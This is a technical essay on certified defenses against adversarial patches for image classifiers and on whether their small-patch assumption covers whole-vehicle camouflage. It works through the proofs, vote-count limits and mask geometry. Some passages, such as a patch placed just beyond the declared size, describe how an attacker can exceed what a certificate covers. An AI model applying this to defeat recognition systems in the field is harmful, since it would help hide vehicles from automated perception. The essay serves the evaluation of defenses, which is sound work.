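# Certified patch defenses and whole-vehicle camouflage: how far the size assumption reaches

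## What a patch certificate promises and what a camouflaged vehicle changes

A certified patch defense runs an image-recognition model in a way that comes with a proof that, for certain images, nobody can change the model's answer by altering a small part of the picture. Researchers developed these defenses with stickers in mind, such as a printed square on a tabletop or some black and white blocks on a road sign. But an army can paint, wrap or net a whole vehicle until hardly any of its original surface is visible. Whether a proof about small squares is relevant to such a vehicle depends on what the proof assumes about size, and that assumption is easy to misread.

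An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "banana". An object detector returns a labeled box for each object it finds in an image. An attacker usually wants a classifier to return the wrong label and a detector to miss the object. The first certified patch defenses were for classifiers.

### Patches and the limit they put on an attacker

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make the model err. Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) with a photograph of a banana on a table, which a standard classifier labelled "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table, the same classifier labelled the image "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. They had made the sticker by adjusting its pixels step by step to raise the average "toaster"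 score over many images, with the patch at random positions, scales and rotations. The sticker therefore works in scenes its makers never saw. This is worrying for makers of automated cars because, as *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) points out, one person can share a working pattern and others can use it against every system with the same perception component.

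Most earlier work on adversarial examples let the attacker change every pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. A patch attacker may change only some of the pixels, but by any amount. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) argued in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that this is the more realistic model of a physical attack, because someone with stickers or paint can alter only the object, which may occupy a small part of the image.

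That argument includes paint as well as stickers, and it supports a limit equal to the size of the object in the picture. This limit is small for a stop sign on the far side of a junction, but a vehicle can fill a fifth of the frame. The argument therefore gives no basis for a limit of 2 percent.

### What the proof covers

A threat model is the exact set of changes that an attacker is assumed able to make. For patches one can write it in a line. Let x be the original image and let r be a grid of the same size that holds 0 inside the attacked region and 1 everywhere else. The attacker may then submit any image of the form

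x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and z is any image at all. Outside the region the picture stays as it was, and inside it anything goes. The size limit sits in the list of permitted regions r. Normally that list holds every position of one square with a side of p pixels on an image w pixels wide, which makes (w − p + 1)² positions if the image is square.

A certificate is a proof that, for a given image x, the defended model returns the correct answer for every x′ in this set. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, including those by attackers who know the model's weights and how the defense works. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images that the model classifies correctly and that also carry a certificate. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack. For detectors, the counterpart to certified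 accuracy is certified recall, the share of labelled objects that the detector provably still finds under attack.

Surviving a set of known attacks is a much weaker achievement than certification, as Chiang and colleagues showed with two older defenses. Local gradient smoothing dampens areas where neighbouring pixel values change abruptly, as they tend to in patches. Digital watermarking masks areas to which the classifier's error is unusually sensitive. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, a standard attack with a 42 by 42 pixel patch left the two defended classifiers with 78 and 56 percent accuracy. When Chiang and colleagues adapted the attack to the defenses, accuracy fell to 14 and 13 percent. Since the defenses had not changed, the earlier figures had mostly measured the weakness of the standard attack.

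A certified defense guarantees a minimum accuracy against any attack inside its threat model. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) tested *PatchCleanser*, a defense that blanks out parts of the image in two rounds and compares the predictions, against attacks of two strengths on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was 77.2 percent under the weaker attack, which tried one patch position with 100 rounds of optimization, and 69.9 percent under the stronger one, which tried ten positions with 200 rounds. A still stronger attack inside the threat model might lower accuracy further, but not below the certified 63.6 percent.

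Chiang and colleagues built the first such floor for patches with a technique called interval bound propagation, which is simple enough to follow by hand:

1. Fix one position for the patch. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so give each pixel inside the patch the whole interval from 0 to 1, and each pixel outside it its actual value.
2. Push the intervals through the network layer by layer. If a layer multiplies by weights W and adds b, intervals with midpoints c and half-widths d turn into intervals with midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|d.
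3. At the end, compare scores. If the lowest possible score of the true class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, no patch at that position can succeed.
4. Repeat for every position. A 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image has 784 of them, and a certificate needs all 784 to pass.

The intervals overestimate what the attacker can do, so the check may reject a safe image but never certifies an unsafe one. Patch size matters directly because each additional attacked pixel can only widen the intervals. On MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, certified accuracy was 91.6 percent for a 2 by 2 patch and 62.0 percent for a 5 by 5 patch. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, the best model reached 30.3 percent certified accuracy against a 5 by 5 patch, about 2.4 percent of the image, and its clean accuracy was only 47.8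 percent. The method's inventors considered it unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

### Where 1 to 3 percent came from

The 2 percent figure predates the proofs. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) placed patches of 42 by 42 pixels on images of 299 by 299 pixels, covering just under 2 percent of each image, and kept them off the main object, usually in a corner. With pixel values limited to those an ordinary image can hold, its reusable patches changed the classifier's original label in 78.9 percent of attempts.

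They also wrote that they were not attempting a physical attack, but later papers have not always included this qualification when citing the 2 percent figure. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022) repeats the figure and adds that the attack took place in the digital domain, while *Filtered-ViT* (2025) cites the same result as a stronger real-world threat. The printable patches that motivated the research were much larger. According to Karmon and colleagues, the patches made by Brown and colleagues had to cover about 10 percent of the image to work in about 90 percent of the tested conditions, and a disguised version needed about 35 percent. The two attacks had different aims, so the comparison is imperfect.

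The certified defenses that followed Chiang and colleagues moved to ImageNet and kept the patch near that size. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) kept the 42 by 42 square. Its method classifies many narrow strips or blocks of the image separately and counts their votes. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reported results for one square covering 1, 2 or 3 percent of the pixels, placed anywhere in the image, even over the main object. PatchCleanser used the same sizes. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used 3 percent, a square of about 39 by 39 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

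The PatchCleanser paper gives two reasons for considering a single square patch. Earlier papers had used the same setting, so keeping it makes results comparable. Even one small square is also very hard to certify against, because the attacker knows the defense and controls the patch's position and content. In results from the time, for a patch covering 2 percent of the pixels, PatchGuard certified only 26.0 percent of ImageNet test images, a large improvement on the 14.0 percent that derandomized smoothing certified in the same comparison.

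These are good reasons for a research community to hold a benchmark fixed, but they are not evidence of how much of a scene an attacker can cover, and the papers do not present them as such. In these papers, the defender has to estimate a conservative upper bound on the patch before setting up the defense. Xiang and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation of PatchCleanser, because underestimating the patch's size or shape undermines the guarantee. Anyone who wants to use such a proof for a vehicle has to supply this bound and cannot use the benchmark's 3 percent in its place.

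### Share of the image, share of the vehicle

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a vehicle that fills a rectangle of 112 by 80 covers 8,960 of the 50,176 pixels, or 17.9 percent. The size of an attack on this vehicle can be measured by its image share, which is the fraction of the whole image that the attacker controls, or by its object share, which is the fraction of the vehicle's visible pixels that the attacker controls. In the table, each patch lies entirely on the vehicle.

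| Attacked region | Pixels | Image share | Object share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 22 by 22 | 484 | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Patch, 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 2.0% | 11.4% |
| Patch, 39 by 39 | 1,521 | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Whole-vehicle pattern | 8,960 | 17.9% | 100% |

A whole-vehicle pattern is paint, wrap or netting over all or nearly all of the visible surface. In this picture it is almost nine times the size of the 2 percent patch in either column. The mismatch with the proofs is slightly worse than the table shows, because the standard proofs assume square patches. A certificate against a square also covers any shape that fits inside it, as Chiang and colleagues note. But the smallest square that contains this vehicle measures 112 by 112, a quarter of the image, and a net that extends past the hull would need a larger square.

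Moving the patch or the camera can change one share without changing the other. A patch in the corner of the frame, as in LaVAN, has an object share of zero whatever its image share. If the same camera views the vehicle from three times the distance, the vehicle shrinks to roughly 37 by 27 pixels and its paint covers 2 percent of the image. That image share is ordinary for a benchmark patch, and the vehicle would fit inside the 39 by 39 square of the 3 percent setting, but the paint's object share is still 100 percent.

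Certified defenses report the patch's share of the image, but the researchers who develop them recognize that its share of the object also matters. Chiang and colleagues expected defense to be possible if the patch is small enough and does not cover a large portion of the main object. In the PatchCleanser experiments, with the patch held at 2 percent of the image, certified accuracy was generally higher for pictures with larger objects. The paper's explanation is that a patch of that size can hide a small object completely.

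Attackers have a reason to cover more of the surface. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) reports that patch attacks do not fool classifiers consistently in the physical world, in part because the viewpoint shifts. Brown and colleagues advised readers who printed their toaster sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. When a vehicle turns or a drone circles it, a flat patch can appear at a bad angle or drop out of view, but part of a pattern that covers every side is always visible.

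### Which image is the clean one

Certification requires a clean image with a known label, because the procedure has to check that predictions are correct. Researchers therefore compute certified accuracy on labelled test sets, and Xiang and colleagues state in the PatchCleanser paper that they do not aim to guarantee correctness for individual images in deployment. Certified accuracy estimates how robust the defense will be on those images, provided that they resemble the test set.

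For a repainted vehicle, the clean image x shows the same vehicle in its ordinary paint, with the same pose, light and background. The region r is the vehicle's outline, and the new pattern is one of the many possible fillings z. A certificate for that region would cover every paint scheme. In the field, x is unavailable, but an experimenter can photograph the vehicle before it is repainted or render both versions.

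A check run on a photograph of an already camouflaged vehicle treats the paint as part of the clean image, so the result does not evaluate the camouflage. If the pattern has fooled the model, the label is wrong and there is nothing to certify. If it has not, a certificate at the 2 percent setting means that adding a 32 by 32 pixel patch anywhere on the photograph would not change the model's answer. The proof does not cover what a different coat of paint would have done.

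## Proof by counting votes: the largest region derandomized smoothing can certify

The proof in derandomized smoothing uses patch size only to count the votes a patch could affect, so calculating the largest region the method could certify requires no trained model or photographs.

### One band at a time

Levine and Feizi built on their earlier defense against attackers who can change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. That defense shows a classifier a few randomly chosen pixels, blanks out the rest, repeats this with new random pixels and returns the most common answer. An attacker can affect only the rounds that include an attacked pixel.

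The defense did badly against patches, because scattered pixels hit a compact patch more often than a compact group of pixels does. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with a 3 by 3 patch in an 8 by 8 image. Four random pixels include at least one patch pixel 46 percent of the time, while a 2 by 2 block overlaps the patch only 25 percent of the time. So they kept the visible pixels together. For an image w pixels wide and bands b pixels wide, the procedure is:

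1. Keep the vertical band of b columns that starts at the left edge, and blank out every other pixel.
2. Give the result to the base classifier, a neural network trained on pictures with the same kind of blanking, and record its answer as a vote.
3. Move the band one pixel to the right and repeat until a band has started at every column. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left edge, so there are exactly w bands.
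4. Count the votes. The class with the most votes is the defended model's answer, and a tie goes to the class that comes first in the list of labels.

The method is "derandomized" because it tries every band instead of a random sample. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to pick 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, so the earlier defense could only estimate the vote, and its guarantee held only with high probability. A CIFAR-10 picture has just 32 bands, so the base classifier can process all of them. The count is therefore exact, and the proof doesn't depend on chance.

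The base classifier votes for every class whose score passes a threshold, so it can vote for several classes or none. Abstaining helps on MNIST, where many bands are plain black. With the best band width chosen for each case, the threshold raised certified accuracy on the validation images from 22.2 to 53.2 percent. On CIFAR-10, where nearly every band shows something, it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

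### Why the winner needs a double lead

Suppose a 32-pixel patch occupies columns 100 to 131 and the bands are 19 pixels wide. The first band to touch the patch covers columns 82 to 100, and the last starts at column 131, so 50 bands touch it. In general, a patch p pixels wide touches p + b − 1 bands of width b. The remaining bands contain no attacked pixels, so the base classifier classifies them as it would without the patch.

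The proof assumes the worst about the bands that the patch touches. In each of them the attacker may remove the winner's vote and add one for a rival, which cuts the winner's lead by two. The winner therefore needs a lead of 2(p + b − 1) votes on the clean image. Written out, with n_c for the number of votes that class c receives there, the certificate requires

n_c ≥ n_c′ + 2(p + b − 1) for every other class c′,

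plus one extra vote wherever c′ comes earlier in the list of labels and would win a tie.

With 50 bands at risk, the required lead is 100 votes. If "truck" has 150 votes and "bus" has 40, the worst possible attack leaves "truck" ahead by 100 to 90, so the image is certified. If the votes were 140 to 50, the same attack would put "bus" ahead.

Two features of this proof matter for vehicles. The votes do not depend on p, so a single count is enough to find every patch size the certificate covers. When b is 19, a lead of 110 certifies the image against any patch up to 37 pixels wide. The patch's height does not affect the certificate, because each column band runs the full height of the image. Levine and Feizi state the theorem for square patches, but their argument also covers a stripe p pixels wide and as tall as the image.

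### The ceiling

No class can have more than w votes, and no rival can have fewer than zero. The largest possible lead is therefore w, and a column certificate is impossible once 2(p + b − 1) exceeds w, which means for any p above

w/2 − b + 1.

The method can certify a region of exactly this size only if every vote goes to the first class in the list of labels, so for every other class the limit is one pixel lower.

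In the block version, the base classifier sees a square of b by b pixels. A square image has w² block positions, a patch touches (p + b − 1)² of them, and the winner must lead by twice that number. The ceiling on patch width is therefore w/√2 − b + 1. At w = 224 and b = 19, that is 140 pixels, compared with 94 for columns. But a block that small shows very little of the picture. In the appendix to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), Salman, Jain and colleagues tried ImageNet blocks from 55 to 115 pixels wide, and 75 was among the best sizes. At b = 75 the ceiling is 84 pixels, lower than for the 19-pixel columns.

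| Image width | What the classifier sees | Largest p the formula allows | Share of the image, as a square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | Columns, b = 19 | 94 | 17.6% |
| 224 | Columns, b = 25 | 88 | 15.4% |
| 224 | Blocks, b = 75 | 84 | 14.1% |
| 32 | Columns, b = 4 | 13 | 16.5% |
| 32 | Blocks, b = 12 | 11 | 11.8% |

The column widths of 25 for ImageNet and 4 for CIFAR-10 come from Levine and Feizi, and the width of 19 is what Salman and colleagues used for most of their ImageNet tests. Levine and Feizi got their best block result on CIFAR-10 with the 12-pixel block.

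All five ceilings are far above the 1 to 3 percent used in the benchmarks. The vote count allows a certificate for a patch of 10 percent of the image, and a column certificate could in principle cover about 40 percent if one counts the full-height stripe. But these limits assume a perfect base classifier. A real one misclassifies many bands, so certified accuracy falls to near zero at patch sizes well below the ceilings.

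Levine and Feizi reached this limit when they let the base classifier see several separate bands at once. An MNIST image has 28 columns, and a 5-pixel patch covers five of them. Of the 3,276 ways to choose three columns, 1,505 include a covered one, just under half. With four columns, 11,620 of the 20,475 choices do, which is more than half, so no lead in votes is large enough to certify the image. The paper reports every multiple-column certificate that is mathematically possible for this patch. With one-pixel columns, the maximum is three, where certified accuracy was at most 9.4 percent.

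### The vehicle in the picture

Suppose the attacked region is the whole outline of the vehicle from the previous section, 112 by 80 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. With 19-pixel columns, the vehicle touches 112 + 18 = 130 bands, so the attacker can change 58 percent of the votes. The winning class would need a lead of 260 votes, which is impossible for any base classifier because there are only 224. The 75-pixel blocks fail too, because the vehicle touches 186 × 154 = 28,644 of them, and twice that number is more than the 50,176 blocks in the image.

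Horizontal bands do better because the vehicle is wider than it is tall. (Levine and Feizi tried rows only on MNIST, where they certified 45.3 percent of the validation images, against 53.2 percent for columns.) The vehicle touches 80 + 18 = 98 row bands, so the required lead is 196 votes out of 224, and a certificate is possible. But even if all 98 of those bands vote "vehicle", at least 98 more votes must come from the 126 bands that contain no vehicle pixels. Those 98 are enough if the other 28 bands abstain or vote for rivals that have almost no votes. If every band must cast exactly one vote and the dissenters agree on a single rival, "vehicle" needs 112 of the 126.

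A base classifier might do this if it has learned that wheel tracks or certain kinds of road usually appear with a vehicle, in which case the certificate would depend on the scenery.

Moving the vehicle farther away removes the first obstacle but not the second. At three times the distance, the vehicle measures about 37 by 27 pixels, well under the ceiling. The table compares this distant vehicle with the near one and an ordinary 32 by 32 patch, again for b = 19.

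| Attacked region | Bands touched | Lead needed | Bands that show some of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the near vehicle, columns | 50 | 100 | 130 |
| Whole near vehicle, columns | 130 | 260 | 130 |
| Whole near vehicle, rows | 98 | 196 | 98 |
| Whole distant vehicle, columns | 55 | 110 | 55 |
| Whole distant vehicle, rows | 45 | 90 | 45 |

Bands that show the vehicle can supply the entire lead needed to certify against the patch. A whole-vehicle pattern touches every band in which the vehicle appears, so those bands can supply at most half of the required lead, at any distance. The share of the image covered determines whether the certificate is arithmetically possible, while whether the vehicle can provide the votes depends on how much of it is covered.

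### What later versions improved

Later work tightened the count and replaced the base classifier. Levine and Feizi's count is stricter than necessary because it ignores where the votes are. Suppose that the true class wins every third band of a 224-pixel image, for 75 votes, and that the base classifier abstains on the rest. A 32-pixel patch touches 50 neighbouring bands, so the theorem requires a lead of 100 votes and cannot certify the prediction. Yet no run of 50 neighbouring bands holds more than 17 of the 75 votes, so the true class still wins by 58 votes to 50 under the worst attack.

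PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, uses these positions and also changes the vote. For each class, it discards the run of p + b − 1 bands with the most evidence for that class. This removes the support an attacker adds for a rival class inside the patch. But the true class may lose two runs, one to the attacker and one to the defense. In the example, the true class keeps at least 75 − 17 − 17 = 41 votes, and the rival keeps none. Applied to Levine and Feizi's bands, this method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 14.0 to 15.7 percent for patches covering 2 percent of the image.

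The maximum certifiable region size does not change. When 2(p + b − 1) reaches w, the two runs together cover every band, leaving none for the true class. Under a plain majority vote, the limit exists simply because an attacker who controls more than half of the votes can determine the predicted class.

*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023) combines several classifiers. For each possible patch region, it lists the labels that an attacker could force each classifier to output, and it certifies the image if every combination of those labels gives the same majority label. It can therefore certify some images even when an attacker can change the output of some classifiers. It would not help where each classifier is itself a band vote and the patch controls more than half of the bands in each, because the attacker could then make all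 of them output any label.

The larger gain came from changing the base classifier. Levine and Feizi used convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels and build up a view of the whole image over many layers. When most of the image is blank, these networks do much of their computation on the blank part. Salman and colleagues used vision transformers instead. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Its layers then pass information between all the tokens. For a band, Salman and colleagues discard the tokens of squares that are entirely blank. Accuracy hardly changes, since each remaining token still carries its position. A smoothed vision transformer took 14 seconds to process 1,024 ImageNet pictures, while a smoothed convolutional network of similar size took about 150.

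The transformer also classified the bands more accurately, by up to 12 percentage points on ImageNet, and certified accuracy against 2 percent patches rose from 18.3 to 31.6 percent. But Salman and colleagues used Levine and Feizi's guarantee unchanged. The number of bands that a patch touches depends on geometry alone, so a better network can certify more images but cannot enlarge the largest region the method can certify.

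One of their refinements, widening the bands from 19 to 37 pixels at test time, lowers the ceiling on certifiable patch size from 94 pixels to 76. It raised the clean accuracy of their largest transformer from 69.3 to 73.2 percent, while certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches stayed at about 38 percent. The lower ceiling would matter only for patches much larger than those in the benchmark.

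Another refinement keeps only every tenth band, which cuts the running time by a factor of about ten. The patch then touches (p + b − 1)/10 bands, rounded up, and since the total shrinks in the same proportion the ceiling barely moves. (The appendix prints this formula with the spacing of the bands in place of b. That looks like a slip, since with every band kept it would give p instead of p + b − 1. The reported results also fit the version with b: certified accuracy with 19-pixel bands was identical for patches of 1 and 2 percent, and patches 23 and 32 pixels wide both touch five such bands.)

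Salman and colleagues caution that if the only informative part of a picture is small, many bands will miss it, and clean accuracy may suffer. This applies to pictures of distant vehicles.

*Filtered-ViT*, a recent paper, builds on the same vote but first replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its surroundings, in windows up to 7 pixels wide. It reports accuracy under particular attacks, 46.3 percent with four patches of 1 percent each. Filtering before the vote would make certification harder, because it can spread an attacked pixel's influence by three pixels in every direction. The count would then have to treat a patch p pixels wide as p + 6 pixels wide, which would lower the ceiling for 19-pixel columns from 94 to 88 pixels. The filter can also weight pixels by attention scores, which might spread the influence further.

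All the band counts above treat a band as lost as soon as a single attacked pixel falls inside it, even if 18 of its 19 columns are clean. This is often too pessimistic, because in an ordinary convolutional network, as Xiang and colleagues note, a patch far from the centre of a feature's field of view has very little influence on that feature. A proof that some of these marginal bands keep their vote would reduce the number at risk and raise the ceiling on p. For a whole-vehicle pattern, though, the clean part of such a band shows only background.

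## Proof by masking: what PatchCleanser must still recognize

Derandomized smoothing shows the classifier one narrow band of the picture at a time, whereas PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, hides one part and shows the classifier everything else. PatchCleanser works with any image classifier, and the correct label doesn't need a majority. It can therefore provide certificates for much larger regions than bands allow, provided the classifier can still recognize the picture with two masks over it.

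### Two rounds of masks

A mask is a rectangle that blanks out the pixels beneath it. PatchCleanser starts from a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. The default set is a grid of six by six, or 36 masks. The defense then works as follows:

1. Classify the image 36 times, each time under a different mask. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
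2. Otherwise, note the most common answer and list the masks that gave a different one.
3. Take a mask from the list, leave it in place and classify the image again with each of the 36 masks added as a second mask. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer. If not, go on to the next mask on the list.
4. If the list runs out, return the most common answer from the first round.

Suppose a 32-pixel patch on a vehicle makes the classifier predict "boat" whenever any part of the patch is visible. In most positions, only one of the 36 masks covers the patch completely, so the first round gives 35 predictions of "boat" and one of "vehicle". The mask that produced "vehicle" has removed the patch, so a second mask can only hide more of a clean image. If the classifier still recognizes the vehicle under every second mask, step 3 returns "vehicle", even though most first-round predictions were "boat".

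A first mask that covers only part of the patch may produce a different wrong answer, such as "crane". One of the second masks then covers the whole patch, and the answer returns to "vehicle". Because the second-round answers differ, PatchCleanser discards "crane".

### The proof, and where it uses the size of the patch

The certificate rests on a property of the clean image that Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. For an ordinary classifier F and a clean image x with true label y, the property is that

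F(x ⊙ A ⊙ B) = y for all masks A and B in the set.

A and B may be the same mask, so the condition also covers each mask used alone. With 36 masks, there are 36 such cases and 630 pairs of different masks, so checking one picture takes 666 classifications, none of which involves an attack.

Now let x′ be any attacked version of x, and let C be a mask that covers the whole attacked region. All the altered pixels lie beneath C, so x′ ⊙ C = x ⊙ C, and the classifier gives the same answer under C as it would have given on the clean image. The existence of C is the covering assumption. The algorithm can return an answer at three points, and the proof uses the assumption at each of them:

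1. Step 1 never returns a wrong label. By the covering assumption and two-mask correctness, the answer under C is y. If all 36 answers agree, they agree on y.
2. Step 3 never returns a wrong label. Whichever mask is already in place, C is one of the second masks. By the covering assumption, adding C removes the patch, so at least one of the 36 answers is y, and a unanimous answer can only be y.
3. Step 4 never returns a wrong label. If the most common first-round answer is wrong, C is on the list, because its answer is y. By the covering assumption, every second-round answer with C in place is also y, so step 3 would already have returned y.

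The proof doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or how many masks fail to remove it. The region's size matters only because some mask has to cover the whole region.

### How large the masks become

The masks must be larger than the patch, because 36 of them cannot start at every pixel. Along one axis, a patch p pixels wide has w − p + 1 possible starting positions. With k masks per axis, each mask has to handle

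s = ⌈(w − p + 1)/k⌉

of these positions. This number is also the stride, the distance from the start of one mask to the start of the next. To cover the patch at s neighbouring positions, a mask needs a side of

m = p + s − 1.

PatchCleanser applies both formulas separately to width and height, so the region and the masks can be rectangles. For a 224-pixel image and six masks per axis, the results are:

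| Declared region | Stride | Mask | Hidden by one mask | Most that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 33 | 64 by 64 | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| 112 by 112 | 19 | 130 by 130 | 33.7% | 64.8% |
| 192 by 192 | 6 | 197 by 197 | 77.3% | 97.1% |
| Vehicle outline, 112 by 80 | 19 across, 25 down | 130 by 104 | 26.9% | 53.9% |

With a 32-pixel patch, at least 84 percent of the image stays visible. With a 112-pixel patch, two masks in opposite corners leave only a 94-by-94-pixel square visible in each of the other two corners. With a 192-pixel patch, those squares shrink to 27 by 27 pixels, and the classifier has to identify the right class from less than 3 percent of the image. The masking formulas don't cap the patch size the way 19-pixel bands cap it at 94 pixels, so whether a certificate exists for these larger patches depends on the classifier.

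Using more masks makes each one smaller, but never smaller than the patch. With a mask at every possible position, s is 1 and m equals p. For the vehicle outline, this would take 113 × 145 = 16,385 masks, each exactly as large as the vehicle, and certifying a single picture would mean checking more than 134 million pairs of masks.

### Recognizing a vehicle that the mask has removed

Even at the 2 percent benchmark setting, the classifier must work with much more than the patch hidden. In the running example, the patch covers 11.4 percent of the vehicle, but two 64-pixel masks can hide up to 69 percent of it if the vehicle is in the middle of the frame. Almost a third remains visible, which may be enough for a good classifier.

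When the attacked region is the vehicle's whole outline, the covering assumption guarantees that at least one mask removes the vehicle completely. Each mask is 18 pixels wider and 24 pixels taller than the vehicle, so it also removes some of the ground around it. Two-mask correctness requires the classifier to output "vehicle" for that masked image, both on its own and with any second mask added. For a vehicle in a corner of the frame, the two masks can leave as little as 46 percent of the image, all of it background. Choosing different masks doesn't avoid this, because the proof requires a mask that removes the whole vehicle.

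The problem also arises at three times the distance, where the vehicle is only about 37 pixels wide. The 64-pixel masks of the 2 percent setting can hide the vehicle completely in most of its possible positions, and the 69-pixel masks of the 3 percent setting can hide it in all of them. Even a certificate against an ordinary sticker then requires the classifier to answer "vehicle" when no vehicle is visible. At half the original distance, the vehicle fills the width of the frame, at 224 by 160 pixels. The masks are then 224 by 170, and two of them can cover the whole image, so PatchCleanser could certify only the label the classifier gives to a blank image.

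Training can make a classifier better at recognizing masked images. By default, Xiang and colleagues blank out two squares of 128 by 128 pixels at random places in each training picture and keep the label unchanged, a technique called Cutout. This teaches the classifier to recognize an object without relying on any one part. But when a square hides the whole object, training rewards guessing the label from the surroundings.

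### When the declared size is too small

The formulas guarantee coverage only up to the declared patch size. For a declared patch of 32 pixels, the first two masks along an axis cover columns 0 to 63 and columns 33 to 96. A 33-pixel patch on columns 32 to 64 extends one column beyond the first mask and starts one column before the second, so no mask covers it completely. An attacker who knows the mask set can choose this position.

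Without a mask that covers the whole region, all three parts of the proof fail. Every first-round picture contains some of the attacker's pixels, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the model labels all 36 "boat". If it did, step 1 would return "boat" without a second round.

The clean image would still pass the certification check, because two-mask correctness depends only on that image and the declared masks. The certificate would be valid for patches up to 32 pixels but would not apply to the larger one. The larger patch might still fail, since one visible column may be harmless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

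A vehicle's paint exceeds the 2 percent setting by far more than one column. The vehicle measures 112 by 80 pixels, which is larger than a 64-pixel mask in both directions, so no mask can cover it. Even if two masks together covered the whole region, the proof would not hold, because it requires a single mask that covers the region.

Declaring too large a region is safe, since a certificate for a 112-pixel patch also covers smaller ones. However, fewer images then pass the check. When Xiang and colleagues overestimated the patch size, clean accuracy barely changed but certified accuracy gradually fell. For a vehicle that drives towards the camera, the declared region has to be large enough for the closest view.

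The defender does not need to know the exact shape. The PatchCleanser paper gives six shapes, from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5, and any rectangle that covers at most 1 percent of the image fits inside at least one of them. Using masks for all six restores the covering assumption. PatchCleanser can also handle several separate regions, but this takes more computation. For two painted vehicles in one frame, it would need to apply masks in pairs, and certification would have to check every combination of up to four masks. With a grid of 36 masks, that is 66,711 masked images, compared with 666 for a single region.

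### Cheaper masking

PatchCleanser usually needs 36 classifications for a clean picture, and each mask on the list in step 3 can add another 36. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that PatchCleanser processed 2.1 ImageNet pictures per second, while an undefended vision transformer on the same hardware processed 191.7.

The PatchCleanser paper includes an alternative second round, called challenger masking, that needs fewer classifications. It applies two masks that led to different labels at the same time and eliminates one of them based on the new label. It repeats this until only one label is left. A mask that covers the patch is never eliminated, because two-mask correctness ensures that every combination containing it gets the true label. The number of classifications grows linearly with the number of masks rather than quadratically, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.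 The certificate still requires two-mask correctness for the same masks, so its dependence on size is unchanged.

PatchCURE saves time by splitting the network in two. The first part runs only once, and each feature it produces depends on a limited window of pixels, called its receptive field. PatchCURE then applies double masking to the grid of features instead of the pixels, so only the second part runs repeatedly. In the fastest version, this second part is so small that the defense processed 189.9 images per second, almost as many as the undefended transformer.

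This speed comes with a greater sensitivity to patch size. An attacked pixel can corrupt every feature whose receptive field contains it. If the receptive fields are v pixels wide and start t pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can corrupt up to

⌈(p + v − 1)/t⌉

features along one axis, and a mask has to cover all of them. The top line has the same form as the band count in derandomized smoothing, with v in place of b.

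One version of PatchCURE divides a 224-pixel image into 7 by 7 blocks of 32 pixels and processes each block separately in the first part of the network. The vehicle can touch 5 × 4 of these blocks, so one mask has to hide 41 percent of the features, and two masks can hide 76 percent. The corresponding figures for PatchCleanser's pixel masks are 27 and 54 percent. The fastest version uses seven strips, each 32 pixels wide and spanning the image. The vehicle can touch five strips if they are vertical and four if they are horizontal. Either way, two masks can hide all seven, leaving the second part of the network with nothing from the picture. This calculation fits PatchCURE's own tests on larger patches, in which Xiang and colleagues found the fastest version the most sensitive to patch size. With double masking, PatchCURE still needs an estimate of the patch's size and shape.

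*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drops the second round. It places the masks so densely that, wherever the patch is, several of them (six in the main experiments) each cover it completely. The classifier runs once for each mask. If all the labels agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly six times, it returns that one. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

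The number of classifications therefore grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but CertMask needs many more masks. The count depends on how much larger each mask is than the patch. For a 32-pixel patch, Lyu and colleagues use 48-pixel masks, a difference of 16 pixels, and obtain sixfold coverage by overlapping three masks along one axis and two along the other. Their formula then gives

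⌈3 × 224/16⌉ × ⌈2 × 224/16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

By default, PatchCleanser needs 36 classifications for most clean pictures and at most 1,296 for an attacked one. CertMask needs more classifications than PatchCleanser on a typical picture and only slightly fewer in PatchCleanser's worst case.

CertMask's proof also has a gap. The four theorems, proved in the extended version of *CertMask* (2025), establish when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed, but not that the voting rule returns the correct label. Suppose the six masks that remove the patch all give "vehicle". The attacker's pixels are at least partly visible under the other 1,170. If one of those also gives "vehicle" and the remaining 1,169 give "boat", no label appears exactly six times, and CertMask returns "boat". An attacker may not be able to control a real classifier so precisely, but a certificate has to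 rule this out. Lyu and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, but without a proof that the voting rule returns the correct label, their figures are not established guarantees.

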